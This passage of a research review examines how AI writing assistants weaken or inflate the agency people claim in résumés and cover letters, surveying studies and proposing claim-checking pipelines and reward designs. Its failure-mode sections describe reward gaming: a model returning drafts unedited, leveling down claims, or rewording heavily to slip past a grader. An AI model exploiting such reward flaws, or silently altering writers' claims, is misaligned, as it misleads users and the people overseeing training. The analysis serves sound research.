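|---|---|---|
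| GPT-3.5 | 34.40 | 35.50 |
| Mistral | 45.81 | 57.06 |
| Llama 3 | 56.81 | 34.02 |

The results were just as uneven within each model. Llama 3's score for professor reviews fell from 92.9 to 14.1, but its score for biographies rose from 37.1 to 58.9. Across the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of text, the score fell in four and rose in five.

The gap between men and women responded better, narrowing in seven of the nine combinations. But a gap can narrow in ways a writer wouldn't want. In GPT-3.5's reference letters, the share of agentic sentences fell from 57.9% to 53.1% for men and from 53.3% to 52.0% for women, so the gap narrowed mainly because the men's letters lost agency. In Llama 3's letters, the gap narrowed because the share rose more for women, from 55.5% to 64.5%, than for men, from 60.2% to 67.8%. If the models edited cover letters this way, GPT-3.5 would weaken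 writers' claims and Llama 3 would inflate them.

These models are old, but newer tests have also found general instructions unreliable. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither a statement encouraging diversity nor a request to explain the reasoning consistently reduced gender bias in hiring decisions. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) cites some earlier studies in which step-by-step reasoning reduced social bias and others in which it increased bias. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026) tested instructions such as "do not default to a male protagonist" on eight models and concluded that such instructions were not a reliable remedy. None of these studies had a model edit a user's draft.

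Prompts can change how much agency a model's text attributes to people. When the model in *Contaminated Collaboration* wrote career plans by itself, the neutral prompt produced nearly equal shares of agentic sentences for men and women, while the biased prompt halved the women's share and barely changed the men's. The biased prompt described exactly how to write about each group, whereas the instruction "display no biases" does not specify what to change.

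A request for fairness is also hard to follow in a single edit, because bias is a difference between many texts and a model editing one cover letter has no access to its edits of other people's. It is also unclear what level of agency would be fair. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* points out that a model tuned to match a population reproduces that population's current patterns, while one tuned for balance imposes its developers' values. The draft is an easier target for an editor, because it already shows how much the writer wants to claim.

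### Asking for the same claims

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, the prompt for revising résumé summaries tells models to keep every claim in the draft, add no achievements, and preserve all job titles and numbers. It also forbids them to exaggerate or downplay seniority, scope or impact.

The paper doesn't report whether the models followed their instructions. Its researchers measured how similar the summaries were in meaning and wording, but they used those scores to adjust their analysis of which summaries models preferred. The paper also prints nine models' revisions of one summary, which allows a small check. The applicant had written "Motivated to maintain customer satisfaction and contribute to company success". GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral and Qwen kept a form of "contribute", and GPT-4o mini changed it to "supporting". DeepSeek and all three Llama models wrote "drive"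 or "driving". One Llama version lists 20 years of "experience driving customer satisfaction and company success", which turns the applicant's motivation into a record of achievement.

One example can't establish a rate, and these models are from 2024. But other specific instructions have also only partly worked. Models asked to preserve certainty still strengthened or weakened about two in five scientific claims, and asking models to preserve the writer's voice reduced style changes by about a third.

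Rules about factual accuracy can also miss changes in framing. Nghiem and colleagues told their models to stay "fully faithful to the resume" and to make every factual statement traceable to it. Summaries of the same résumé still varied widely in agency, because the same line can support both "the ability to direct staff" and "staff management".

An instruction for agency would therefore have to mention roles and work in both directions. A user could try this:

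> Keep my role in everything I did as I stated it. For example, don't change "led" to "helped" or "helped" to "led." If you leave out anything I did, tell me.

This wording is untested, but it costs nothing and makes the result easy to check.

### Rewriting only the communal sentences

A version of Wan and Chang's paper with "Benchmarking and Mitigating" in its title proposes a more targeted method. A model first writes a text, and the agency classifier labels each sentence as agentic or communal. The model then receives the labeled text and lists replacements for the communal phrases, leaving the agentic sentences unchanged.

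This selective rewriting gave the best result in five of the nine combinations of model and text, the fairness instruction in two, and doing nothing in two. The comparison used only 96 prompts for each kind of text, or about 12 per group if the eight groups were equal in size, so chance could have changed some of these rankings.

The method reduces bias by raising agency, whether or not the original text supports it. The prompt's example describes a lawyer called Jenny who is "always warm and helpful to all her coworkers". The suggested replacement credits her with "great leadership in her team", although the original contains nothing about her leading anyone.

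That would be a poor edit for a user who wanted to keep the draft as it was. Someone who writes "I looked after the two newest nurses" may consider that the most important sentence in the letter, and changing it to a claim of leadership would make it false. The method would also miss many weakened claims, because it leaves a sentence alone whenever the classifier still labels it as agentic.

When a claim has become weaker or stronger than it was in the draft, an editor could usefully repair the phrases that changed it and leave the rest alone.

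### Two tests of résumé pipelines

Two studies from July 2026 tested systems that tailor résumés to job descriptions. Both mainly looked for invented content, so they reveal more about inflated claims than about weakened ones.

In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 improve ten made-up résumés. Takano paired each résumé with two job descriptions and ran each pairing three times, which gave 60 outputs per condition. For each résumé, Takano listed the claims it contained and plausible qualifications it lacked. Gemini 3.5 Flash used these lists to count problems in the outputs, including invented qualifications, inflated roles and dropped qualifiers such as "basic". Gemini correctly judged whether an output had any problems in 18 of the 20 outputs that were checked manually.

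| Condition | Outputs with a problem | Problems per output | Original claims retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 96.7% | 6.80 | 97.6% |
| Prompt with strict factual rules | 50.0% | 0.92 | 99.2% |
| Ordinary prompt, then human review | 75.0% | 2.82 | 99.4% |
| Newer model (Claude Fable 5), ordinary prompt | 90.0% | 4.65 | 99.8% |

The strict rules against specific errors, such as adding unsupported facts or upgrading a qualifier, removed 86% of the problems. This was a much clearer success than any of the requests for fairness, but half the résumés still contained something the applicant had not claimed.

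Takano did the human review personally, using the list of claims and a fixed order of checks. The review corrected every invented identity but only 12 of 22 missing qualifiers. A change from "led" to "helped" is as small as a missing qualifier, so a reviewer might miss it as often. Applicants know their own careers, which should help them, but they don't usually have a list of claims to check against.

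The high retention rates could include weakened claims, because the judge counted a claim as retained if its substance was still there in other words. "Launched the product" could become "helped launch the product" and still count. The strict rules also banned upgrades but not downgrades, so a model could follow them by understating everything, and this study's measures would barely have detected it.

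The model inflated roles most for career changers. With the ordinary prompt, a résumé that combined design with web development had 12 changes of role or scope across 12 outputs, while one that combined German legal practice with localization had 36, including legal work rewritten as leadership of localization programs. The test used only one résumé at each distance between specialties, so this pattern needs a larger test.

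In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) tested a system with five layers of protection on 25 made-up résumés. They did not test how the layers affect agency, so the last column below is an assessment of what each layer could do for it.

| Layer | What it does | Would it catch "led" becoming "helped"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dates | Tells the model which technologies existed during each job | No |
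| 2. Cloud services | Restores a job's original text if the rewrite adds a new cloud provider | No |
| 3. Structure | Rejects a rewrite that loses a job, or more than one bullet point from a job | No |
| 4. Instructions | Ban invented employers, altered degrees and shortened lists | Probably not |
| 5. Second model | Compares the rewrite with the original and can reject it | Possibly |

With GPT-4.1 nano and no randomness in its word choice, the unprotected system made 2.48 detected errors per résumé. The instructions alone reduced this to zero. Adding the other layers step by step gave rates between 0.08 and 0.16, or two to four errors across all 25 résumés, but these differences are too small to mean much. With all five layers, two other models made 0.04 and 0.12 errors per résumé, compared with 5.36 and 4.44 without protection.

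Indukuri and Agrawal conclude that instructions are enough for a capable model at low randomness, but that weaker models and higher randomness require the other layers. Their experiments can't show this, because the two researchers tested the instructions alone on only one model, with no randomness. The reductions in errors are also partly circular, because layer 2 uses the same code as the detector that counts cloud-service errors, which made up 55 of the 62 errors in the first unprotected run. Indukuri and Agrawal acknowledge that this guarantees a count of zero for those errors.

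Some details matter more for agency than for the study. One rewrite changed "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst", which the study dismisses as a likely false alarm. But for a reader who wants to know whether the applicant led anyone, the change probably inflates the applicant's role.

Their method for restoring lost bullet points also shows why counting isn't enough. After repeated failures, the software adds back missing bullet points by position. If a job had six and the rewrite has four, it adds the original fifth and sixth. But if the model had dropped the first two, the résumé would now repeat the last two and still lack the first two. To restore the right achievements, the software has to identify which ones are missing.

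### A pipeline that follows each claim

A pipeline could combine these parts to protect the agency people claim. It could use the earlier grades of 3 for a sole lead, 2 for a shared lead, 1 for helping and 0 for a missing claim. Nobody appears to have built and tested such a pipeline.

1. **Extract.** Before any editing, a model lists the agency claims in the draft, with a grade and the exact source sentence for each.
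2. **Edit.** The assistant revises the draft under an instruction to keep the writer's role in each claim.
3. **Align.** A second model finds the passage in the edit that describes the same act, or reports that there is none.
4. **Compare.** The second model grades that passage, looking at one claim at a time.
5. **Restore or flag.** If the grade has changed without a request from the writer, the assistant repairs that passage only. If it fails, the software puts back the writer's own sentence. If the comparison is unclear, the writer sees both versions and chooses.
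6. **Check again.** The second model repeats the comparison, because a repair can damage a neighboring claim.

Suppose that a school librarian writes this in a self-review:

> I started the reading club and ran it all year. I helped the IT team move the catalog online, and I persuaded the council to pay for a second librarian.

The assistant returns:

> Launched a popular year-round reading club and led the move to an online catalog. The council also agreed to fund a second librarian.

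| Claim | Draft | Edit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the reading club | 3 | 3 | None |
| Ran the club all year | 3 | 0 | Restore the claim |
| Helped move the catalog online | 1 | 3 | Restore "helped" |
| Persuaded the council | 3 | 0 | Restore the claim |

A check for fabrication would catch "led the move" and "popular", which have no support in the draft. It would probably accept the other two changes, because the club and the second librarian are both still there. The claim pipeline needs a fabrication check as well, since "popular" isn't a change to any claim on its list. The repaired text could be:

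> Launched a reading club and ran it all year. Helped the IT team move the catalog online and persuaded the council to fund a second librarian.

The extraction step can borrow from *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking* (Abhinav, 2026), which describes a system that records which old résumé or career record each piece of text came from and keeps newly generated text out of the entries for particular employers. The evaluation covered one candidate and nine job descriptions and did not measure how accurate the tracking was. The system also saves some generated text for reuse, which is risky for agency because a claim downgraded in March could become the source for a résumé in June. A claim list should always point back to words the writer wrote or approved.

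The comparison step needs its own safeguards. Kaliutau's checklist for model judges covers frequency, scope and causes but not who did the work, so a pipeline that checks claims of agency would have to add that item. Even with the checklist, one of the four judges approved 19 of 80 altered passages, and another wrongly rejected 8 of 77 passages whose only change was a heading. The checking model should also come from a different developer than the editing model, because a model might be too lenient with its own edits. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, most models preferred the summaries they had revised to the human originals.

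An imperfect checker could still help. Suppose an editor downgrades 10 of 100 claims, and a checker catches 80% of downgrades but wrongly flags 5% of intact claims. It would catch eight of the ten and raise four or five false alarms among the other 90. If the pipeline responds to each flag by restoring the writer's wording, the worst result of a false alarm is usually a clumsy sentence. If it asks the writer instead, about a third of its questions will be pointless, and people who already accept most suggestions without reading them may start to ignore the questions too. The pipeline should therefore repair clear changes automatically, list the repairs, and ask only when the writer's meaning is unclear.

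### Hiding the writer's name

A model rarely needs the writer's name to edit a cover letter. Software can replace the name with a placeholder before the model receives the draft, then restore it. Deleting the name is riskier. When Takano left names out of the résumés to protect privacy, the model invented identity details in 6 of 60 outputs with the ordinary prompt and in none under the strict factual rules.

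The model may also get the name from the user's profile or an earlier chat, so the software has to block those sources too. If the software also hides pronouns such as "she" in a third-person biography, the model may guess the writer's gender. The models in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* skewed male when they had to choose a character's gender. Replacing each pronoun with a placeholder would avoid the guess.

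Hiding the writer's name removes any effect the name has on the edit, but it doesn't prevent downgrades that happen under any name. Other clues to the writer's background would also remain, as they did in the German résumés. Some are part of the achievements themselves. A writer who "captained the women's rugby team" can't hide her gender without making the claim less specific, and if she removed the whole line, she would lose an example of leadership.

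Style is even harder to hide. To disguise a habit of hedging or writing "we", another model would have to rewrite the draft before the editor sees it, and that rewrite could weaken the claims before anyone had listed them. The claim pipeline compares each edit with the writer's own draft, so it doesn't need to hide the style. A developer could test whether this comparison is enough by running the matched hedged and direct drafts described earlier through the pipeline.

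## Training models to keep the writer's claims

No published method appears to train a model directly to keep the agency that writers claim. Such training could change the editing habits that prompts and checks have to correct every time a model edits. Researchers have trained models to raise or lower the agency of a story's characters, to edit the way people do, to repair code without rewriting it, and to learn from users' corrections. These methods supply most of what training a model to keep agency claims would need.

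### Steering agency in story sentences

*POWERTRANSFORMER*, a 2020 model that rewrites sentences to change a character's agency, is the earliest of these. Its developers had no pairs of sentences that described the same event with different agency, so they made training data from ordinary sentences. They used the verb ratings by Sap and colleagues to label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative in agency, then blanked out the verbs that carried that level. Under this reconstruction objective, the model had to restore the original sentence from the blanked version and the label.

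A second objective, paraphrasing, used 45,000 pairs of film and television subtitles with similar meanings. The model received one subtitle with its agency verbs blanked out and had to produce the other, which taught it to change more than the missing verb. To revise a new sentence, the user supplies the label they want. Given "Darla wanted a soft drink" and a positive label, the model wrote "Darla ordered a soft drink".

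The software also favors suitable verbs while the model writes:

$$P(y_i) = \text{softmax}(l_i + \beta A w)$$

Here $l_i$ holds the model's scores for every possible next word, $w$ is the requested level of agency, $A$ records which words belong to each level, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the boost.

On development sentences, a model trained only to paraphrase reached the requested level of agency 30% of the time. Adding reconstruction raised this to 77%, and adding the boost raised it to 89%. Similarity between input and output stayed at 0.95 or 0.96, so the developers could change a sentence's agency while keeping most of its other content.

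But the event often changed. For example, "Allie was failing science class" became "Allie was taking science class". In a self-description, the new statement would be false. The developers accepted such changes because a pure paraphrase can leave a biased portrayal in place. Human raters judged that the version without the boost preserved meaning better.

The model could also overshoot. The developers used it to raise the agency of female characters in 767 film scripts. In the original scripts, high-agency verbs were more typical of men, with a coefficient of 1.2 in a statistical model of the characters' gender. After the revision, the coefficient was −62.6, and such verbs were far more typical of women. The developers present this as a successful reversal of the bias. In a writing assistant, the same change would overstate the writer's agency, because the instruction to raise agency sets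 no limit.

A faithful editor would aim to keep the draft's level of agency. The blanking method is poorly suited to this because it hides the verb the edit should respect. Three levels of agency are also too few to separate "led" from "co-led".

### Teaching a model to make separable edits

In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) present the method closest to what a writing assistant needs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to edit abusive, unserious or hard-to-follow arguments from online debates. The model returns a list of edits, each with a passage and its replacement, instead of rewriting the whole argument, so the writer can accept or reject each edit separately.

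The training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and a reward function scores them. The algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

It then makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative ones less probable. Because the algorithm compares each answer with the group's average, developers don't need a second model to predict how good an answer should be. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also limits how much one update can change an answer's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

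Ziegenbein and colleagues test each edit in three ways:

- **Similarity.** The sentence must stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by a similarity score. The cutoff comes from a collection of 172,692 human edits.
- **Fluency.** A classifier applies the edit alone and checks that the sentence is still grammatical. An edit that works only together with another edit fails, which is what makes the suggestions separable.
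- **Conformity.** The pattern of kept, deleted, added and replaced words must resemble the patterns in human edits.

An edit counts as human-like, $h(e) = 1$, only if it passes all three tests. The first part of the reward is the share of human-like edits in the list $E$:

$$r_{\text{edit}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} h(e)$$

For the second part, $r_{\text{arg}}$, the software applies only the human-like edits and has a classifier score how appropriate the resulting argument is. An edit that fails a test therefore adds nothing to this score, however much it cleans up the argument. The total reward is a weighted average:

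$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{arg}} + (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{edit}}$$

The researchers tested the trained Llama model on 225 inappropriate arguments and compared it with the same model before training, GPT-5, and systems that rewrite the full argument. The last column gives the similarity between the original and edited arguments.

| System | Edits passing all three tests | Arguments made appropriate | Similarity |
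|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewriting, rewarded only for appropriateness | 11% | 72% | 0.19 |
| Full rewriting, equally rewarded for similarity | 23% | 55% | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 before training | 54% | 40% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1, rewarded only for appropriateness | 32% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1, full reward | 67% | 42% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 62% | 62% | 0.63 |

Of the two trained Llama models, the one rewarded only for appropriateness made nine in ten arguments appropriate but kept little of their original content. The one trained with the full reward kept much more of the content but made fewer than half of the arguments appropriate.

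The comparison with full rewriting is harder to interpret because the rewriting systems used Alpaca, an older model. Even the untrained Llama made more acceptable edits than they did. Training also rewarded the model for passing the three tests, so some improvement on them was certain. Human raters saw smaller gains. They rated the edits' similarity to the original at 4.29 out of 5 before training and 4.41 after, and only the improvement in fluency was statistically significant.

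Ziegenbein and colleagues also fed the model its own output for 11 rounds. The share of appropriate arguments rose from 42% to about 66%, close to the share from full rewriting, but similarity to the original fell by 0.24. Each edit still looked harmless compared with the text just before it. When raters compared versions for overall quality, they ranked the one from the eleventh round first 82% of the time. People who judge quality may therefore reward an editor for drifting from what the writer meant.

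For agency claims, the form of the edits is more useful than the tests. Changing "led" to "helped" would probably pass the tests, because the sentence stays grammatical and similar to the original, and human editors often replace single words. A developer would have to replace the similarity test with one that compares each claim's grade in the draft and in the edit.

### Smaller edits in computer code

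Programmers similarly complain that they ask a model to fix one bug and get back a rewritten function. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) describe a bug that needed a one-line fix, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. To measure this, they planted small bugs in 400 working programs, so they knew the smallest correct repair for each. They defined a repair's excess as the share of the code it changes minus the share that the smallest repair changes.

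Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 combinations of models and settings. It also raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points.

The researchers then compared four ways of training Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on about 4,100 broken programs:

1. **Supervised training** has the model imitate the smallest repair.
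2. **Filtered supervised training** has it imitate the smallest working repairs from its own attempts.
3. **Preference training** shows it two of its working repairs and makes the smaller one more probable relative to the larger. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.
4. **Reinforcement learning** scores the model's new attempts as training proceeds, in the manner of GRPO.

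In reinforcement learning, a working repair with excess $e$ received a reward of $0.1 - e$, and a failed repair received −0.2. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored lower than a failed one.

The table compares bugs of the kinds used in training with 20 new kinds. The last column shows the change in the model's score on a general programming test, in percentage points.

| Training | Working repairs, familiar bugs | Working repairs, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General programming |
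|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Filtered supervised | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Supervised training looked best on familiar bugs but not on new ones. Its excess editing on new bugs was tiny, but that figure is misleading because it covers only the repairs that worked. Preference training made smaller edits than reinforcement learning on familiar bugs (an excess of 0.021, against 0.046), but this advantage did not carry over to new ones. Reinforcement learning kept its edits small on both without damaging the model's general ability.

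Both parts of the reward mattered. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only working repairs, the excess on new bugs was 0.189. The restraint also carried over to real bugs in Java, a language not used in training, where the excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 while the share of repaired bugs barely changed. Training a small set of added weights worked nearly as well as retraining the whole model, which suggests that the model can learn restraint as a preference, without new skills. If so, a developer could add it to an existing writing assistant with fairly little compute.

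A model trained only on résumé bullets might similarly fail on biographies or self-reviews, so agency training needs to be tested on kinds of text it didn't include. But no automatic test can show that a cover letter works, and there is no single smallest repair for one. Penalizing edits for their size would also be a mistake, because a one-word edit can change "led" to "helped", while the faithful edit of the clinic administrator's bullet changed nearly every phrase.

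### Learning from writers' corrections

Developers could also learn from how writers correct an assistant's edits. If many people change "helped" back to "led", their corrections show what the model got wrong. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that one correction provides three kinds of training signal. The corrected text is an example to imitate. It also forms a preference pair with the model's version, with the corrected text as the preferred one. The
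 amount of correction is the third signal, and reinforcement learning can train the model to reduce it.

They tested the first two signals, alone and combined, with Llama 3.1 8B writing summaries and emails. Another language model played a user with hidden preferences, such as a bullet-point style. A thorough user corrected every violation of these preferences, while a partial user corrected only some each time. After training, a thorough user corrected 200 new texts. The table shows the average amount of correction relative to the length of the model's text, so lower is better.

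| Training signal | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the correction | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the correction | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training by imitation worked well for summaries when the user had corrected everything, but it achieved almost nothing when the corrections were partial. Training on preferences worked better with partial corrections, as the researchers' mathematical analysis predicted, but when the user had corrected everything, it produced worse summaries than no training did. Combining the signals produced by far the best summaries but did little for emails when the corrections were partial.

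This approach has a serious weakness for agency claims, because writers often miss changes to them. In the method of Misra and colleagues, text that the user leaves alone gets the best possible score. If a writer overlooks "helped", the model learns that "helped" was right. If the writer fixes only a comma in the same sentence, imitation still trains the model to write "helped", and both versions in the preference pair contain "helped", so the pair provides no signal about the claim.

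The partial user in the experiment is a mild version of this problem. It overlooked different things each time, so its corrections eventually covered every preference. The mathematical results similarly assume that a user always has at least a small chance of producing the ideal text. Real writers may keep overlooking the same thing. In the experiment by Baumler and colleagues, people edited AI drafts in individual ways but left in largely the same AI-like features. If writers also overlook the same downgrades, data from more users would repeat the error instead of averaging it out.

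Unlike the simulated assistant, a writing assistant has the writer's own draft. When the writer restores a claim, a developer can treat that as strong evidence that the assistant made a mistake. An untouched claim isn't evidence either way, so the developer can compare the edit with the draft to find mistakes the writer missed.

### A proposed recipe

The recipe below is a proposal. It combines parts of these methods, and nobody has tested the combination.

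People grade every agency claim in a varied set of real self-descriptions, using the scale from 3 for a sole lead to 0 for a missing claim. The set needs many modest claims as well as strong ones, and some requests for a weaker or stronger claim, so that the model learns when the keep, flag or change rule allows a change.

Developers can train a model on preference pairs that differ only in how much agency the writer claims. To make a pair, they take a faithful edit and alter one claim, for example by changing "Designed the spring exhibition" to "Supported the design of the spring exhibition". The faithful version is always marked as preferred. Because the rest of the text is identical, the model can't learn to prefer one version for its polish or length. Half of the altered versions should strengthen the claim instead of weakening it, or the model will learn that more agency is always better.

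In reinforcement learning on matched drafts, the model edits each draft several times under each of two names, and a reward function scores every edit.

The two names are needed because ordinary reinforcement learning can widen gaps between groups. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained on conversations that mentioned no people, then used GRPO to make it more helpful. Its answers improved, but they also differed more between prompts about women and men, and between prompts about Black and white people.

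Part of the cause was the reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score answers. It gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person. GRPO can't detect such a gap because it compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. The best remedy Demir and colleagues tried was to swap the demographic words in the answers and score the original and swapped versions under the same prompt. This slowed the growth of the gap but did not prevent it.

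Claim grades are easier to compare across names, since a 3 should mean the same for everyone if the grader can't see the name. Let $g_j$ be the grade of claim $j$ in the draft, or the grade the writer asked for, and let $h_j$ be its grade in the edit. With $N$ claims in the draft, the average downgrade and inflation are

$$D = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_j \max(g_j - h_j,\, 0) \qquad I = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_j \max(h_j - g_j,\, 0)$$

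A claim that the model invents gets a draft grade of 0. These measures use the size of each change, while the downgrade rate counts every weakened claim equally. Under the downgrade rate, an edit that had already changed "led" to "co-led" could drop the claim altogether without scoring any worse.

The reward for one edit is

$$R = Q - \lambda_D D - \lambda_I I - \lambda_G\big[\max(D - \bar{D}',\, 0) + \max(I - \bar{I}',\, 0)\big]$$

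$Q$ is the quality of the writing from 0 to 1, and $\bar{D}'$ and $\bar{I}'$ are the averages for edits of the same draft under the other name. The term in square brackets further penalizes edits that distort the claims more than edits under the other name do. The three weights $\lambda$ set the size of each penalty.

Suppose that a teacher drafts this:

> The summer course was something I designed, and me and a colleague taught it. I also helped with getting students to sign up.

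The three claims have grades of 3, 2 and 1. The model proposes three edits:

- **Faithful:** "I designed the summer course, taught it with a colleague and helped recruit students."
- **Downgraded:** "I contributed to designing and teaching the summer course and helped recruit students."
- **Inflated:** "I designed and taught the summer course and led student recruitment."

Suppose $\lambda_D = \lambda_I = 1$, $\lambda_G = 0.5$, and edits under the other name have an average downgrade of 0.10 and no inflation. The quality scores are invented, and the two unfaithful edits score slightly higher because they sound smoother.

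| Edit | Grades | $Q$ | $D$ | $I$ | $R$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 3, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | +1.40 |
| Downgraded | 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.56 |
| Inflated | 3, 3, 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 | −0.84 |

The reward for the downgraded edit is $0.90 - 0.33 - 0.5 \times (0.33 - 0.10) \approx 0.45$. Only the faithful edit has a positive advantage, so training makes only that edit more probable. If the reward were quality alone, the advantages would be −1.41 for the faithful edit and +0.71 for each of the others, and training would teach the model to distort the teacher's claims.

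*GDPO* (2026) describes a drawback of adding all parts of the reward into one number. GRPO rescales the totals within each group, so two edits with total rewards of 0 and 1 get exactly the same advantages as two edits with totals of 0 and 2. A fault in two parts of the reward may therefore count no more than a fault in one. *GDPO* instead rescales each part separately before adding them.

### How the training could fail

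The safest way for a model to avoid changing a claim is to return the draft unedited. If the teacher's draft has a quality score of 0.40, returning it unedited earns 0.40, half as much as the faithful edit and as much as the inflated one. If the developer doubled all three penalties, the downgraded edit would fall to 0 and the inflated one to −0.10, while the unedited draft would still earn 0.40. A model that seldom found the faithful edit would then learn to return drafts unedited.

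Tests catch a model that returns faulty code unchanged. For prose, *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) offers a substitute. It gives 4 points for leaving a correct sentence alone, 2.1 for fixing a faulty one, 0.1 for trying and failing to fix it, and −0.05 for returning it unchanged. *CSRP* (2026), a method for correcting Chinese text, rewards an edit for how much it improves the text relative to how much it changes. Either method could be adapted to drafts with known faults, so that copying a clumsy draft always scored lower than a careful attempt to improve it.

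A model can also close the gap between names by weakening everyone's claims. Philosophers call this leveling down, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that common fairness methods in machine learning have the same effect. It would happen here if the reward penalized any difference between the names. Suppose that edits under the other name have an average downgrade of 0.33 and that the penalty is twice the absolute difference. The faithful edit would then score only $0.80 - 2 \times 0.33 \approx 0.13$, while the downgraded edit would match the other group and score 0.57. The proposed formula avoids this by penalizing only the edit that treats its writer worse. It also keeps the ordinary penalty for downgrades, even when both names are downgraded equally. A test should therefore report the downgrade rate for each name as well as the gap between them.

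Inflation becomes likely when nearly every claim in the training drafts already has the highest grade, because a model could then learn to write "led" everywhere without being penalized. Self-improvement methods carry a similar risk. In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025), a model revised a cover letter according to a principle of "Directness and Assertiveness", which made the letter bolder regardless of what the applicant had meant to claim. The reward also needs a separate penalty for unsupported facts, because the grades don't cover scope.

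Bias in the judge is the hardest failure to rule out, because training can turn a judge's small preference into a consistent tendency in the model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open models. They had each reward model score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models scored agency words such as "success" relatively higher, while the Gemma-based models favored communion words such as "love".

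The difference came from the underlying models. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models of both kinds on identical data, the difference narrowed, but it took roughly 100,000 human preferences to mostly disappear. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that much training. One-word answers are very different from edited cover letters, but a developer who chose a reward model for its general quality could unknowingly choose one that scores "led" higher than "supported", or the reverse.

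In a long text, a slight preference for modest claims can outweigh the penalties. Changing one "led" to "helped" in a letter with ten claims produces a $D$ of $2/30$, or about 0.07. The AI reviewers in the study by Liao and colleagues seemed to reward cautious wording by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge of quality gave modest claims the same bonus, and the model made the same change under both names, the letter with "helped" would score higher than the one with "led". To prevent this, the developer would have to use a larger weight for long texts or penalize the total loss instead of the average.

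Developers can use the preference pairs to measure this bias before training starts. The two texts in a pair differ only in the strength of one claim, so the judge should give them the same quality score. If it regularly scores the weaker or the stronger version higher, developers can correct the scores or choose another judge.

The model that grades the claims can also make mistakes. If it misses more changes in heavily reworded text, as Kaliutau's judges did, training would reward the editing model for rewording heavily, because fewer of its downgrades would be penalized. The reward could then rise even as the edits got worse. To detect this, people who can't see the reward would have to grade the claims in new samples of edits periodically during training.
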